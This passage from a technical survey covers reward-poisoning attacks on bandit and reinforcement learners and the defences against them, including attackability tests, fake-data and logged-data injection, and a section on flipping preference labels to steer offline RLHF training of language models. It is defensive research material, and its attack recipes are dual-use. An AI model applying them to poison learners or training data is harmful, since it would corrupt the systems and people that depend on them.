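| Generalised linear | After the choice | Known | d(1 + κ)C | D/(d(1 + κ)) |
| Linear, noise with ε = 1/2 | After the choice | Known | d·T^(1/6)·C | D/(d·T^(1/6)) |
| Linear, attacker shifts θ | Before the choice | Unknown | C, plus a √C term | D |

### Setting prices

In contextual pricing, a seller learns even less from each round than a news site does. A customer arrives with a feature vector x and is willing to pay exactly θ·x. The seller posts a price and sees only whether the customer buys. A price slightly above θ·x loses the whole sale, while one slightly below it loses only the difference. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* studies an attacker who can falsify whether the customer appears to have bought, where C is the number of rounds attacked.

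If the seller knows C, they can achieve regret of order dC + d² log T. In the simplest version, the seller also learns whether each price was close to the customer's true value. The seller sorts the close prices into 2C + 1 separate collections. Once a collection covers the relevant features, it gives an interval for a new customer's value. The attacker can corrupt at most C collections, so the seller posts the (C + 1)-th largest of the intervals' lower ends.

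At least one of the C + 1 largest lower ends comes from an honest collection, so the price cannot be too high, and at least one of the C + 1 smallest does too, so it cannot be much too low. Each collection needs on the order of d observations, which gives the dC term. When the seller sees only sales, it stores some prices that were not close and needs about d log T additional collections to outnumber them. The seller's prices follow a fixed rule, so an attacker can work them out in advance.

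A seller who does not know C cannot tell how many collections to keep. It uses a single one and tests it by occasionally charging slightly more than the predicted value. If the customer still buys, the prediction was too low and the seller starts again. Against an attacker who decides whether to attack before the seller draws its price, this gives regret of order

dC + d² log T + d (log T)²

with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

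With ten features, a million customers and constants set to 1, the clean part of the bound rises from about 1,400 to 3,300 if the seller doesn't know C. To cause a loss of 200,000, an attacker must attack a minimum of just under 20,000 rounds, whether or not the seller knows C. For a loss of 3,000, the minimum is about 160 rounds if the seller knows C, but the bound gives no minimum if the seller doesn't.

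Some such penalty is unavoidable even with a single feature. Suppose a seller could guarantee regret of order C plus a term smaller than (log T)², with probability at least 1 − 1/T. When every customer is willing to pay 1/2, each higher price loses a sale, so this guarantee would limit the seller to fewer than about (log T)² tests of higher prices. If we divide the run into about log T stretches, the seller makes fewer than about log T of these tests in at least one stretch.

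Now suppose customers will pay 1. If s rounds come before that stretch, the attacker falsifies all of them so that customers seem to refuse any price above 1/2. It then attacks s more rounds, chosen at random within the stretch. Because there are so few tests, they all fall in attacked rounds with probability greater than 1/T. In that case, the seller never notices the mistake and charges half of what it could for the whole stretch. The stretch can be many times longer than s, so the loss exceeds any fixed multiple of the 2s attacked rounds.

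## Problems in which cheap poisoning is impossible for structural reasons

In an ordinary bandit, an attacker can promote a target article with little corruption by erasing clicks on all the others, because the learner estimates each article separately. When articles share features, erasing those clicks can also lower the learner's estimate for the target. On some problems, promoting the target therefore requires a lot of corruption or is impossible, even though the learner has no defence against poisoning.

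### A target halfway between its rivals

In the previous section's example, the match report, budget story and stadium piece have click rates of 20%, 10% and 15%. The stadium piece's features, (0.5, 0.5), are the average of the other two articles' features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A strong attacker wants the site to show the stadium piece to almost everyone.

In the linear model, the stadium piece's click rate is the average of the other two, whatever θ is. Two numbers cannot both lie below their own average, so no θ makes the stadium piece better than both other articles. If the attacker erases clicks on those two, the estimate for the stadium piece also falls. Fake clicks on the stadium piece also raise the estimate for at least one of the other two.

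LinUCB, the linear version of UCB that Li and colleagues ran on Yahoo's front page, never chooses the stadium piece. Like OFUL, it scores each article by its estimated click rate plus a multiple of the uncertainty u(x). The stadium piece's estimate is the average of its rivals' estimates, but its uncertainty is below the average of theirs, because u(x) behaves like a length and the midpoint of two vectors with different directions is shorter than their average length. One of the rivals therefore always scores higher, however many rewards the attacker falsifies. The site loses nothing, since the stadium piece is never better than both rivals.

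### The test for linear bandits

In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) identified which linear problems have this kind of protection. A problem is attackable for a given target if an attacker can steer every learner with sublinear regret to that target at sublinear cost, and unattackable if at least one such learner withstands every attack of sublinear cost.

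Their test looks for a false parameter θ̃ that gives the target the largest possible margin ε over the other arms, under three conditions.

1. The target keeps its true mean reward, so θ̃·x = θ·x for the target's features x.
2. Under θ̃, every other arm's mean is at least ε below the target's.
3. The length of θ̃ is at most 1, which is the limit the model sets for θ.

This is a convex program, which standard software solves quickly. The problem is attackable if and only if the largest margin, ε*, is positive.

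If ε* is positive, the attacker replaces every non-target arm's reward with a random reward whose mean is determined by θ̃. The cost is then sublinear for the same reason as in the oracle attack on ordinary bandits, with ε* as the margin. The first condition ensures that the attacker never has to alter the target arm's rewards.

For the other direction, the proof shows by contradiction that every attack of sublinear cost fails against LinUCB when ε* is zero or negative.

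1. LinUCB would play the target almost T times, and nearly all of those rewards would be genuine. Its estimate of the target's mean would therefore approach the truth.
2. Whenever LinUCB plays the target, the target has the highest score. But its uncertainty is by now much smaller than that of the rarely played arms, so its estimated mean must be strictly higher than theirs.
3. LinUCB's own estimate of θ, with a tiny correction, would then be a false parameter with a positive margin, which contradicts the assumption about ε*.

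The table applies the test to variations on the news site. The false rates are never below zero because click rates cannot be negative.

| Target | Other articles | False click rates that help the target most | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium piece | Match report, budget story | All three 15% | 0 |
| Stadium piece | Match report only | Match report 0%, target 15% | 0.15 |
| Shorter stadium piece, features (0.4, 0.4) | Match report, budget story | Both rivals 15%, target 12% | −0.03 |
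| Longer stadium piece, features (0.6, 0.6) | Match report, budget story | Both rivals 15%, target 18% | 0.03 |
| Budget story | Match report, stadium piece | Match report 0%, stadium piece 5%, target 10% | 0.05 |

The stadium piece is easy to promote when its only rival is a match report. The learner infers that readers dislike sport and would click on 30% of budget stories, but the site has no budget story to show them. To promote the longer piece, the attacker has to erase clicks on match reports and add fake clicks to budget stories.

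Without the third condition, linear programming duality makes the test geometric. Suppose the longest weighted average of the other arms' feature vectors that points in the same direction as the target's vector is c times as long as that vector. If the target's mean reward is r > 0, then ε* = r(1 − c). For the shorter stadium piece, c is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which gives the −0.03 in the table. If no average points in the target's direction, the target is attackable. Adding the third condition can only reduce ε*, so a target with c of at least 1 is protected with or without it. The operator can calculate c from the features without knowing θ.

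In an ordinary bandit, each arm has a separate feature, so no average of the other arms points in the target's direction. Wang, Xu and Wang conclude that these problems are attackable for every target. Their proof lowers the other arms by a large amount but omits the third condition, so strictly it requires rewards that can fall far enough. When rewards are clicks, this only requires that the target gets some clicks. Ma and Zhou showed that when arms are unrelated, even learners built for adversarial rewards do not protect against such attacks.

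### Robust learners on attackable problems

An attacker who does not know θ must first estimate the target arm's true mean. Wang, Xu and Wang use a two-stage attack. For the first T₁ rounds, the attacker feeds the learner false rewards that make the target look clearly best, so the learner plays it often and the attacker can record its true rewards. In the second stage, the attacker runs the test with the estimated mean and falsifies only the rewards of non-target arms.

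They applied this to LinUCB and to robust phased elimination, Bogunovic and colleagues' learner for strong adversaries, in the version that is not given C. A longer first stage makes the estimate more accurate but adds corruption. For robust phased elimination, the estimation error adds regret of order T/√T₁. The T₁ rounds of false rewards add regret of order T₁², because this learner's regret grows with the square of an unknown corruption budget. These two terms are equal at T₁ = T^(2/5), where the attack cost and the number of non-target plays are both of order T^(4/5). Against LinUCB, the best T₁ is √T and the attack cost is of order T^(3/4).

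At a million rounds, these orders are about 63,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Attacking the robust learner takes about twice as much corruption, but the amount is still sublinear in the number of rounds. This is consistent with the learner's guarantee, which becomes uninformative once C exceeds about √T, or 1,000.

The attack on LinUCB also needs unbounded rewards, because at the start of the second stage the attacker has to cancel the first stage's false target rewards with a single alteration of order √T. The attacker can skip this step against the robust learner, which can tolerate the leftover corruption.

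In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, both learners played the target arm in most rounds, and attacking the robust one took more corruption. Wang, Xu and Wang drew random problems until they found attackable ones, so the simulations do not measure how common such problems are.

### Routes, trees and ranked lists

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of basic options and sees the outcome of each. For example, a learner that chooses a route through a network sees the delay on every link along it. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the question to these problems. It assumes a strong attacker and measures an attack by the number of outcomes altered.

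The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic options. If an attacker treated each set as a separate arm and used the attacks on ordinary bandits, the attack cost might exceed T at any realistic horizon. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require an attack to succeed once T reaches some polynomial in the number of basic options and a few other quantities.

The attack gives the worst possible outcome to every basic option outside the target set and leaves the target's outcomes alone. If the target set is then strictly the best, the problem is attackable. If another set is still strictly better, the learner CUCB, which computes an optimistic estimate for each basic option and chooses the set that looks best, resists every attack of sublinear cost. The theorem excludes ties because the result then depends on how the learner breaks them.

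Suppose the delay on each link lies between 0 and 1. The attacker's target route has four links with a mean delay of 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total, and a faster route uses two other links. Even if the attacker reports the maximum delay on both, the faster route appears to take only 2.0, so CUCB will choose the target only if the attacker makes the target's total appear to be 2.0 or less. After nearly a million plays, CUCB's averages for the target's links are almost exact, so the attacker has to remove at least about 0.4 per round. An altered report changes a delay by at most 1, so the attack needs about 400,000 altered reports. If the target had only three such links, its delay would be 1.8, and the number of altered reports needed would grow only like log T.

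Some kinds of problem never have this protection. A spanning tree connects all the points of a network without loops, and every spanning tree of a given network has the same number of links. If the attacker reports the maximum weight for every link outside the target tree, no other tree can have a lower total weight. Likewise, if a site recommends a list of items and users click on the first one they like, suppressing every item outside the target list leaves no better selection. The attacker controls which items appear, but not their order. In both cases the attacker needs to know the target but not the true means.

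In other problems, whether an attack is possible can depend on whether the attacker knows the mean rewards. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a problem with n candidate targets, of which only one can be made to look best. An attacker who knows the means can pick that candidate and succeed at low cost, while one who doesn't must get CUCB to try the candidates one after another. To promote one candidate, the attacker suppresses outcomes that belong to all the others, and must later reverse the effect to test the next. Raising one candidate's average back up also adds observations of the rest, which makes their averages harder to move. With the construction's parameter ε set to 0.1, each further candidate takes on the order of ten times as many plays as the one before, so the total grows exponentially in n. In ordinary and linear bandits, by contrast, an attacker can learn what is needed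 at sublinear cost.

The experiments used a network of 1,892 nodes and 7,052 links from Flickr, and ratings of 5,000 films. Attacks on spanning trees and ranked lists succeeded at sublinear cost. The researchers also drew 100 target routes at random and constructed another 100 to fail the test. The attack cost was low on average for the random routes, but it grew linearly for the constructed ones, and the learner hardly ever chose them.

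### Several decisions in a row

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the test to linear Markov decision processes. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At each step, it takes an action in its current state, receives a reward, and moves to the next state. Each state-action pair has a feature vector, and the mean reward and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, which assigns an action to each state.

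The convex program now looks for a false reward parameter for each step. Again there are three conditions.

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least ε more than any other action, counting the rewards that follow later in the episode.
2. The mean rewards of the target actions in those states do not change.
3. Each false parameter has a length of at most √d.

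The target policy is attackable if and only if the largest ε is positive. With one step per episode, this is essentially the test for linear bandits.

Later rewards can prevent an attacker from succeeding by corrupting only a few episodes, even when the actions share no features. Suppose a news site picks an article to show, and some readers then go on to a subscription page, where a visit is worth 0.5 on average. Article A sends 80% of its readers there. Article B sends 20% and earns 0.1 from its own clicks. An attacker who wants the site to show B can't keep changing the subscription page's rewards, because B also leads there in a fifth of episodes. B is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the attacker erases every click on A, A is still worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it remains better unless the attacker can report negative rewards.

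The impossibility proof uses LSVI-UCB, which estimates the long-term value of each action by regularised least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The paper presents it as a standard learner without defences, but the proof requires the regularisation to grow in proportion to √T, whereas the original algorithm keeps it constant. The paper shows separately that regret stays sublinear after this change. The LSVI-UCB proof covers only negative margins, and a shorter argument covers a margin of exactly zero.

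Because realistic tasks are rarely linear, the researchers first trained neural networks to find features that made four simulated tasks approximately linear. In one task, a robot learns to run forwards and the attacker wants it to run backwards. The training is random, so the same task produced attackable features in some runs and unattackable ones in others. For each task, the researchers collected 100 sets of features of each kind and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner learned the target behaviour in 97–100% of cases where the test predicted success, and the attack failed in 88–93% of cases where the test predicted failure.

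These predictions concern the learned features and are not guaranteed to hold for the original task. They are also unreliable when ε* is close to zero. In a separate check on artificial problems, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the reward parameters left the sign of ε* unchanged in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases where ε* was within 0.1 of zero.

### What a structural guarantee covers

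A robust regret bound such as CW-OFUL's covers every linear problem and every attacker goal, as long as the site runs that algorithm and the attacker stays within the budget. A structural guarantee covers only one set of arms and one target, but its protection can be much stronger. Against a strong attacker, a learner with clean regret of order √T can fail on some problem with corruption of about √T. LinUCB has clean regret of that order, yet it withstands any sublinear budget when the target fails the test.

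Whether a small attack works still depends on the learner. Ordinary UCB, which ignores the features and estimates each article separately, also has sublinear regret on the three-article site. An attacker can make it show the stadium piece by erasing every click on the other two. UCB would show each of those about 4,900 times in a million visits, so the attacker would erase at most about 1,500 clicks. The problem still counts as unattackable because LinUCB is robust to such attacks.

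Protecting one target does not limit the site's losses either. If a site running LinUCB has only match reports and the stadium piece, an attacker can promote the stadium piece, and the site loses about 50,000 clicks in a million visits. Adding a budget story prevents that attack, but the attacker can then promote the budget story at sublinear cost, and the site loses about 100,000 clicks.

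## Attackers who can only add records, stay within limits or act before learning starts

Most of the attacks described so far overwrite a genuine reward as soon as the learner plays an arm, and the most efficient ones can change it by any amount. An outsider trying to promote an article on a news site can rarely do either. They can use bots to click on some articles and ignore others, which adds records to the site's data but can't change real visitors' clicks. Each fake record must also be one the site accepts, such as a click or a rating from one to five stars.

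### How a floor on rewards blocks the cheapest attack

Suppose the site has shown Article A 100 times and its average is 30%. An attacker who could add a record of any value could bring that average down to 5% with a single reward of about −25. The lowest reward a click can give is 0, so the attacker has to add 500 fake non-clicks instead. In general, lowering an average of m over n records to ℓ takes

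n · (m − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

records with the lowest allowed reward, r_min. Bringing A down to 1% would take 2,900 records, and no number of them could bring it below 0.

An attacker still needs little corruption to promote a target with a high click rate, because the target's rivals only have to fall to a level well above the floor. If the target's mean is close to the floor, its rivals have almost no room to fall below it.

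### Fake data injection

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, studied an attacker who cannot alter genuine feedback but can insert batches of fake records at any time. These records can be for any arm, including arms the learner is not playing. The learner treats each one as a genuine play, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to the arm's play count and advances to the next round.

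Their attack on UCB uses the version with a bonus of 3σ√(log t / n). It deals with each non-target arm in three steps.

1. The attacker waits until the learner has played the arm log T / δ0² times, for some chosen number δ0. The arm's bonus then stays below 3σδ0 for the rest of the run.
2. The attacker computes a cautious benchmark for the target, ℓ = average(target) − 2β(n(target)) − 3σδ0, where β is the confidence width from Liu and Shroff's online attack.
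3. The attacker adds enough records of value r_min to bring the arm's average down to ℓ. With high probability, the arm's score then stays below the target's until round T, and the learner never plays it again.

The number of fake records per arm and the total change they represent are both of order log T, but the constant factor grows as the target's mean approaches the floor. The theorem requires the target's mean to exceed the floor by at least 3β(1) + 3σδ0. For clicks, with σ = 1/2, ten arms and δ = 0.05, the required gap is more than 5, which is impossible because the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

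Zeng and colleagues point out that the benchmark only has to be above the floor when the attacker injects the records, which is a weaker condition. Article C would fail even this condition. In a million visits without an attack, this version of UCB shows C about 780 times. After that many showings, 2β is still about 0.22, more than twice C's click rate. The benchmark is therefore negative, so no number of fake non-clicks can bring A or B down to it.

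The attack worked on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, which the researchers converted to 0 or 1. They sampled ten films, made the least popular one the target and set δ0 to 0.2. UCB chose the target in 99.68% of a million rounds. Nearly all the other rounds were in the waiting period, when UCB played each of the other nine films 346 times. When the researchers inserted the same records at random times, the learner chose the target only 0.02% of the time. Random timing failed because the number of records needed grows with the number of genuine plays, as in the formula above. A few thousand fake ratings hardly move the average of a film that the learner has already played 100,000 times.

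Many bad ratings at once might alert the site, so a second version of the attack adds at most f records per arm at a time and waits between batches. The waits can be long because UCB's bonus grows slowly. With f = 10, the attack again reached 99.68%. But the proof holds only if the first batch alone pushes the arm's average below the target's, so for small batches it covers only arms with few plays or a small lead.

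In a simulation with ten arms whose means ran from 0.9 down to 0.45, the attack on Thompson sampling reached 99.99% with about 18 fake records on average. This number does not apply to clicks, because by the attack's formula, so few records are enough only if a fake reward can be as low as about −19.

These attacks also rely on the learner getting genuine feedback only on the arms it plays. If readers also rated articles the site had not shown them, those honest ratings would dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues note that the attack might then need a number of fake records proportional to T.

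### Poisoning the log before the learner starts

Many learners start from logged data. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the attacker can only add fake records to this log before launch. The attacker knows T and the learner's algorithm, and wants UCB to choose the target in every round after launch.

When the target's true mean is at or very near the floor, the cheapest attack costs on the order of

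T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3)

records. To see where this comes from, take rewards between 0 and 1 and a target that earns almost nothing. Let ρ be the height above zero at which the attacker keeps the target's average.

1. No rival's average can fall below zero, so a rival's score is at least its bonus. That bonus must stay below about ρ, which requires n ≥ 9σ² log T / ρ² records for each rival.
2. The target's genuine rewards keep pulling its average back towards zero. After nearly T plays, the average is still ρ only if the attacker has added about ρT records with a reward of 1.
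3. The total is therefore about ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ². The sum is smallest when ρ³ = 18σ²(K − 1) log T / T, which gives the order above.

The cost is far above log T because of the second step. In the lower-cost attacks, the target's genuine rewards keep it ahead, so the attacker only has to tamper with the learner's few plays of other arms. Here the attacker also has to outweigh nearly T genuine rewards in advance.

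The table applies this calculation to a site with three articles, a million visitors and σ = 1/2, for an attacker who knows the target's click rate.

| Target's true click rate | Fake clicks on the target | Fake non-clicks on the two rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 1% | 40,000 | 25,000 | 65,000 |
| 5% | Almost none | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 10% (Article C) | Almost none | 6,200 | 6,200 |

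At a click rate of zero, the fake records equal 7.5% of visits. This share falls slowly as the run gets longer, to about 0.9% at a billion visits, so their number still grows sublinearly.

Two thirds of the records in the first row promote the target. Raising ρ by 1% increases the cost of promoting the target by 1% and reduces the cost of suppressing its rivals by 2%. The total cost is lowest when the increase equals the reduction, which happens when promotion costs twice as much as suppression. The paper proves that when the target is near the floor, every attack with a cost close to the minimum has this split.

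Jun and colleagues had advised against promotion because lifting Article C above A would take nearly 200,000 fake clicks. The two results are compatible because the smallest attack here lifts the target by only about 5 percentage points and pushes the rivals below the target's new level. The paper compares this to Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

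Thompson sampling has the same order of attack cost and the same split in the paper's construction. For ε-greedy, the attack cost is only about √(TK log T), and the attacker puts half of the added records on the target. Under UCB, a rival keeps its bonus even when its average is zero, so the attacker needs extra records to shrink that bonus. Against ε-greedy, it doesn't. UCB had a lower attack cost than ε-greedy when the attacker could change rewards without limit, but ε-greedy has the lower attack cost here if the target is near the floor.

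In the paper's experiment, the target was the film *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers had rated four stars or higher, and its rivals were among the most-rated films. UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch. For ten films and a million rounds, the attack requires about 124,000 records by the formula. An attacker who instead set every rival's reward to zero during the run had to intervene in nearly half of all rounds, because UCB kept choosing the rivals. Even with their rewards at zero, *Glitter* led by only 1.6 percentage points, and by the usual analysis UCB may need about 115,000 plays of each rival to detect a lead that small.

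All these costs are calculated for a learner that starts with only a few honest records and treats every record in its log as genuine. More honest records would make the averages harder to move, but they would also shrink the rivals' bonuses, which helps the attacker. The paper does not establish the net effect.

### Altering stored rewards

Some sites collect clicks all day and update their algorithm at night. An intruder with access to the stored data can change the day's rewards just before the update. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) analysed this attack on a linear contextual learner in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*. The attacker wants the site to show a chosen article to a chosen type of visitor until the next update.

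The learner's scores depend linearly on the stored rewards, so the attacker can use standard software to find the smallest change that works. The attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, subject to the target article's score beating every other score by a small margin. The attack can fail only when the stored visits for the target and for some rival carry no information about the chosen type of visitor. The learner then compares the two articles by their bonuses alone, which the attacker cannot change. More stored data therefore tends to make an attack possible for more types of visitor.

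Ma and colleagues tested the attack on 8,000 visits to Yahoo's front page, with 20 articles. For each of three types of visitor, the attack targeted the article with the lowest score. The poisoning effort ratio is the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards, divided by the square root of the summed squared original rewards.

| Visitor type | Flipped rewards | Share of the 8,000 records | Effort ratio | Test visitors whose article changed |
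|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 82 | 1.0% | 0.572 | 54% |
| In between | 9 | 0.1% | 0.189 | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 19 | 0.2% | 0.275 | 50% |

The first attack involves a tiny share of the records but has a large effort ratio because few visitors click. All three rows imply that the original data contained only about 250 clicks, so 82 false ones are a lot. The last column shows that an attack aimed at one type of visitor can change what half of all visitors see.

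Liu and Shroff did the same for ordinary bandits. In their tests, a learner had stored 1,000 rounds of data on five arms. The target arm had a mean of 0, and the other arms' means were drawn at random between 0 and 1. All 1,000 attack trials succeeded. The effort ratio was below 10% for ε-greedy, below 5% for Thompson sampling and below 2% for UCB. UCB plays whichever arm has the highest score, which keeps the scores nearly level, so a small change to the data is enough to give the target the highest score.

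These ratios are for an attack with an easier goal than taking over the learner. The attack succeeds if the learner chooses the target in the next round with a probability of at least 95%. After that, genuine rewards start to correct the error. Raising the target's average also takes only small changes to the data, because the learner has rarely played the target and has few records of it. In the Yahoo tests, all the flipped rewards belonged to the target article.

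### Flipping preference labels

Developers often train language models on human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In offline training, the comparisons form a fixed dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, asked how many of these labels an attacker must reverse to make training produce a model of the attacker's choice. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

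They studied direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the model on the comparisons without first building a separate model of human preferences. In their simplified setting, each answer has a feature vector of length at most 1, and these features and the model's parameters θ together determine how likely each answer is. The minimum number of flips follows in three steps.

1. Training ends at the θ where the gradient of the loss is zero. To make it end at a chosen θ†, the flips have to cancel the gradient g that the clean data produce at θ†.
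2. Flipping one label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, whatever θ is. This vector is the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by a training constant b and given a sign that depends on the label.
3. The difference between two such feature vectors has a length of at most 2, so each flip cancels at most 2b. The attacker therefore needs at least |g|/(2b) flips.

The true number may be much higher, because the available shifts may point in the wrong directions. Some targets are unreachable, and deciding whether any set of flips can reach a given target is NP-hard in general.

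The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so for a given θ† the gradient g usually grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The minimum number of flips is then a fixed share of the data. The paper cites a similar result for attackers who add fake comparisons. Bandit learners take less corruption to mislead because they choose their own data and stop pulling arms that look bad, whereas flipping some labels in a fixed dataset leaves all the other comparisons in place.

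### Converting between units of cost

These papers measure cost by the number of altered records N, the total change C, or the square root of the summed squared changes, E. If no single change is larger than R, then

C ≤ R·N and E²/R ≤ C ≤ √N · E.

For clicks, C = N and E = √N, so flipping 80 of 8,000 clicks gives N = 80, C = 80 and E ≈ 8.9. If the rewards were continuous, changing all 8,000 by 0.01 would also give C = 80, but N would be 8,000 and E about 0.9.

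A lower bound in one unit may therefore be weak in another. The linear regret bound in the earlier ten-arm example gave a minimum of C = 19,000 over a million rounds. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker must alter at least 19,000 rewards. But this implies a minimum of only 19 for E, because the attacker could spread the change evenly over all the rounds.

Injected records are harder to convert into a total change because they don't replace a genuine reward. Zeng and colleagues count each one as the distance between its reward and the arm's true mean, so a fake non-click on Article A counts as 0.3 and a fake click on an article that nobody likes counts as 1. If the two rivals in the first row of the warm-start table are A and B, and each gets the same number of fake non-clicks, the 75,000 records add up to a total change of about 56,000.

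Even after this conversion, a corruption-robust regret bound may not apply, because its proof assumes that every record comes from an arm the learner chose to play. Suppose A has 150 clicks from 500 showings and the attacker adds 1,000 fake non-clicks, a total change of 300. A's average falls to 10%, just as if the attacker had erased 100 genuine clicks. But the fake records also shrink A's bonus by a factor of about 1.7, which altering rewards cannot do, because the learner now counts 1,500 showings instead of 500.

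### Attacks that change no reward

In a contextual bandit, an attacker can falsify the description of the visitor or the articles before the learner chooses. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents such an attack on learners that use neural networks. The attacker sees only the true contexts and the learner's choices, and trains a model to imitate those choices. It then uses the model to find small changes to the features that would make the learner choose a bad arm. On three real datasets, the attack caused up to 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks.

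The budget in that paper limits changes to the features. The clicks can all be genuine, so the reward corruption C can be zero while the site loses clicks in every attacked round. If an attacker tells the site that a sports fan prefers politics, the site will show the wrong article even if its learner has estimated every click rate perfectly. No regret bound that depends only on C can limit this loss.

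An attacker might also intercept the learner's choice, so that the site selects Article A but the visitor sees Article C. The learner then records the visitor's real response to C as a response to A. In an ordinary bandit, a bound for strong adversaries can still cover this if the operator counts each swap as one unit of corruption, because the recorded reward differs by at most one from the reward A would have given. The operator must then add to the bound the clicks lost directly in the swapped rounds, at most one per swap.

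An attacker can also mislead a learner by deleting records, without falsifying any rewards. If A has 30 clicks from 100 showings, removing 20 of the clicked records lowers its average from 30% to 12.5%. Ma and colleagues left deletions and changes to stored contexts for future work, noting that they could make finding the best attack a much harder combinatorial problem.

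## Defences that use trusted data, detection or limits on the attacker's influence

A learner cannot do well if the attacker can alter every reward it sees. The site needs a safeguard, such as a few clicks the attacker cannot alter or a way to detect tampering. It can also keep testing every article, at a small permanent loss, which raises the amount of corruption an attacker needs.

### Buying clean rewards

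Rangi and colleagues let the learner verify rewards. After choosing an arm, the learner can pay for the true reward, which it gets through a secure channel or an audit. In rounds without verification, a strong attacker can replace the reward with any value between 0 and 1.

Their simplest scheme is Secure-ETC, for "explore then commit".

1. The learner tests the arms until it can name the best one with an error probability of at most 1/T, and it verifies every reward it uses.
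2. It plays that arm in all remaining rounds and ignores the rewards.

The attacker cannot alter the rewards in the first phase, and the learner ignores the rewards in the second. The small chance of a wrong choice adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The regret is of order log T/Δ summed over the inferior arms, the same order as without an attack. The expected number of verifications is of order log T/Δ², also summed over the inferior arms.

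Suppose the news site uses arm elimination for the first phase, with the interval widths from the first section. It drops Article C after showing each article about 2,800 times, and Article B after about 11,000. Whatever the attacker does, the site verifies about 25,000 of a million visits and loses about 1,660 clicks. With a billion visitors, it would need only 50% more verifications.

Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the end of the run, so Rangi and colleagues also designed Secure-UCB. It gives each arm the score

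average + 20√(log T / n),

where both the average and the count n include only verified rewards. It also keeps a cautious estimate of the smallest gap, which is zero until the leading arm's confidence interval lies entirely above the others. The learner verifies the arm it plays if n is at most 1200 log T divided by the square of this estimate. Otherwise it ignores the reward. Ignoring a reward leaves every score unchanged, so after the first unverified round the learner plays the same arm until the end. Secure-UCB therefore also commits, but it has no separate exploration phase.

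Its constants are large. With a smallest gap of 0.1 and a million visitors, the threshold is at least 1.66 million showings, so the site would verify every visit. With a billion visitors, it would verify at least 2.5 million showings of Article A.

No amount of reward corruption defeats either scheme, except in the rare runs where the learner draws the wrong conclusion from its clean data. An attacker has to break into the verified channel instead, so the guarantee depends on that channel being secure. The guarantee also requires click rates to stay fixed, because a site that has committed to A will not detect a later drop in readers' interest in it.

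### How many verifications a learner needs

If an attacker reports 0 for every unverified reward, the learner can learn only from its n verified rewards. In the proof by Rangi and colleagues, the probability of playing an inferior arm in a given round is then at least e^(−I·n), where I measures how well one true reward distinguishes two arms. Reducing this bound to 1/T takes (log T)/I verifications. With half as many, the probability is at least 1/√T, so the learner plays inferior arms at least about √T times. Rangi and colleagues proved that if the number of verifications grows more slowly than log T, for example as (log T)^0.9, the regret grows faster than any fixed power of log T.

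This result treats the gaps as fixed. If the site can afford only B verifications, an attacker with unlimited corruption can exploit gaps too small for B clean rewards to reveal. Each of K arms gets about B/K of them, which is too few to detect gaps much below √(K/B). In the worst case, every learner therefore has regret of at least order

T · √(K/B).

For ten arms and a million rounds, the constants in the proof give a loss of at least about 16,000 with 1,000 verifications and 5,000 with 10,000 verifications. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the total of regret and verifications is at least of order T^(2/3), however many verifications the learner uses.

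A capped number of verifications can still limit the damage from a large attack. Secure-BARBAR, designed for weak attackers, verifies the first B/K plays of each arm. In later epochs, if an arm's average strays too far from its verified average, the learner moves it back to the edge of the plausible range. Its regret is of order

K · min(C, T·√(K/B)),

plus BARBAR's clean term, up to logarithms. The attacker still needs corruption of about D/K for damage D up to the second limit, and no amount of corruption achieves more. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for two arms, the second limit is below T only when B exceeds about 10^15. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar bound for strong attackers when the learner knows C, and leave the case of unknown C open.

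In Shi (2026), *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, a team of learners shares the verified data. A learner can recommend an arm with a confidence interval computed only from verified rewards, so the others can ignore recommendations that those rewards do not support. With about K log T/Δ² verifications in total, where Δ is the smallest gap, the team's regret does not depend on the corruption.

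Verified data can also show which unverified feedback to trust. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study a learner whose actions several evaluators score. An evaluator may be honest on some subjects and biased on others. If most evaluators are corrupt on a subject, some of them can give the scores that honest evaluators would give if the opposite action were best, while the rest score both actions equally. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart by any kind of averaging, so in one of them its regret is proportional to T. (The construction in the paper's proof leaves a visible difference between the cases, but imitation of this kind removes it.)

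Their learner audits a random share p of rounds and uses the audits to learn when to trust each evaluator, so it can also use unaudited scores from the trusted ones. If the number of features and the complexity of the biases are fixed, regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p), plus T times the largest bias that the learner tolerates in a trusted evaluator. With a tolerance of 0.01, the last term is 10,000 over a million rounds. In their simulations, the learner found the right actions with 80% of evaluators corrupt, while using the median score did worse than using the average.

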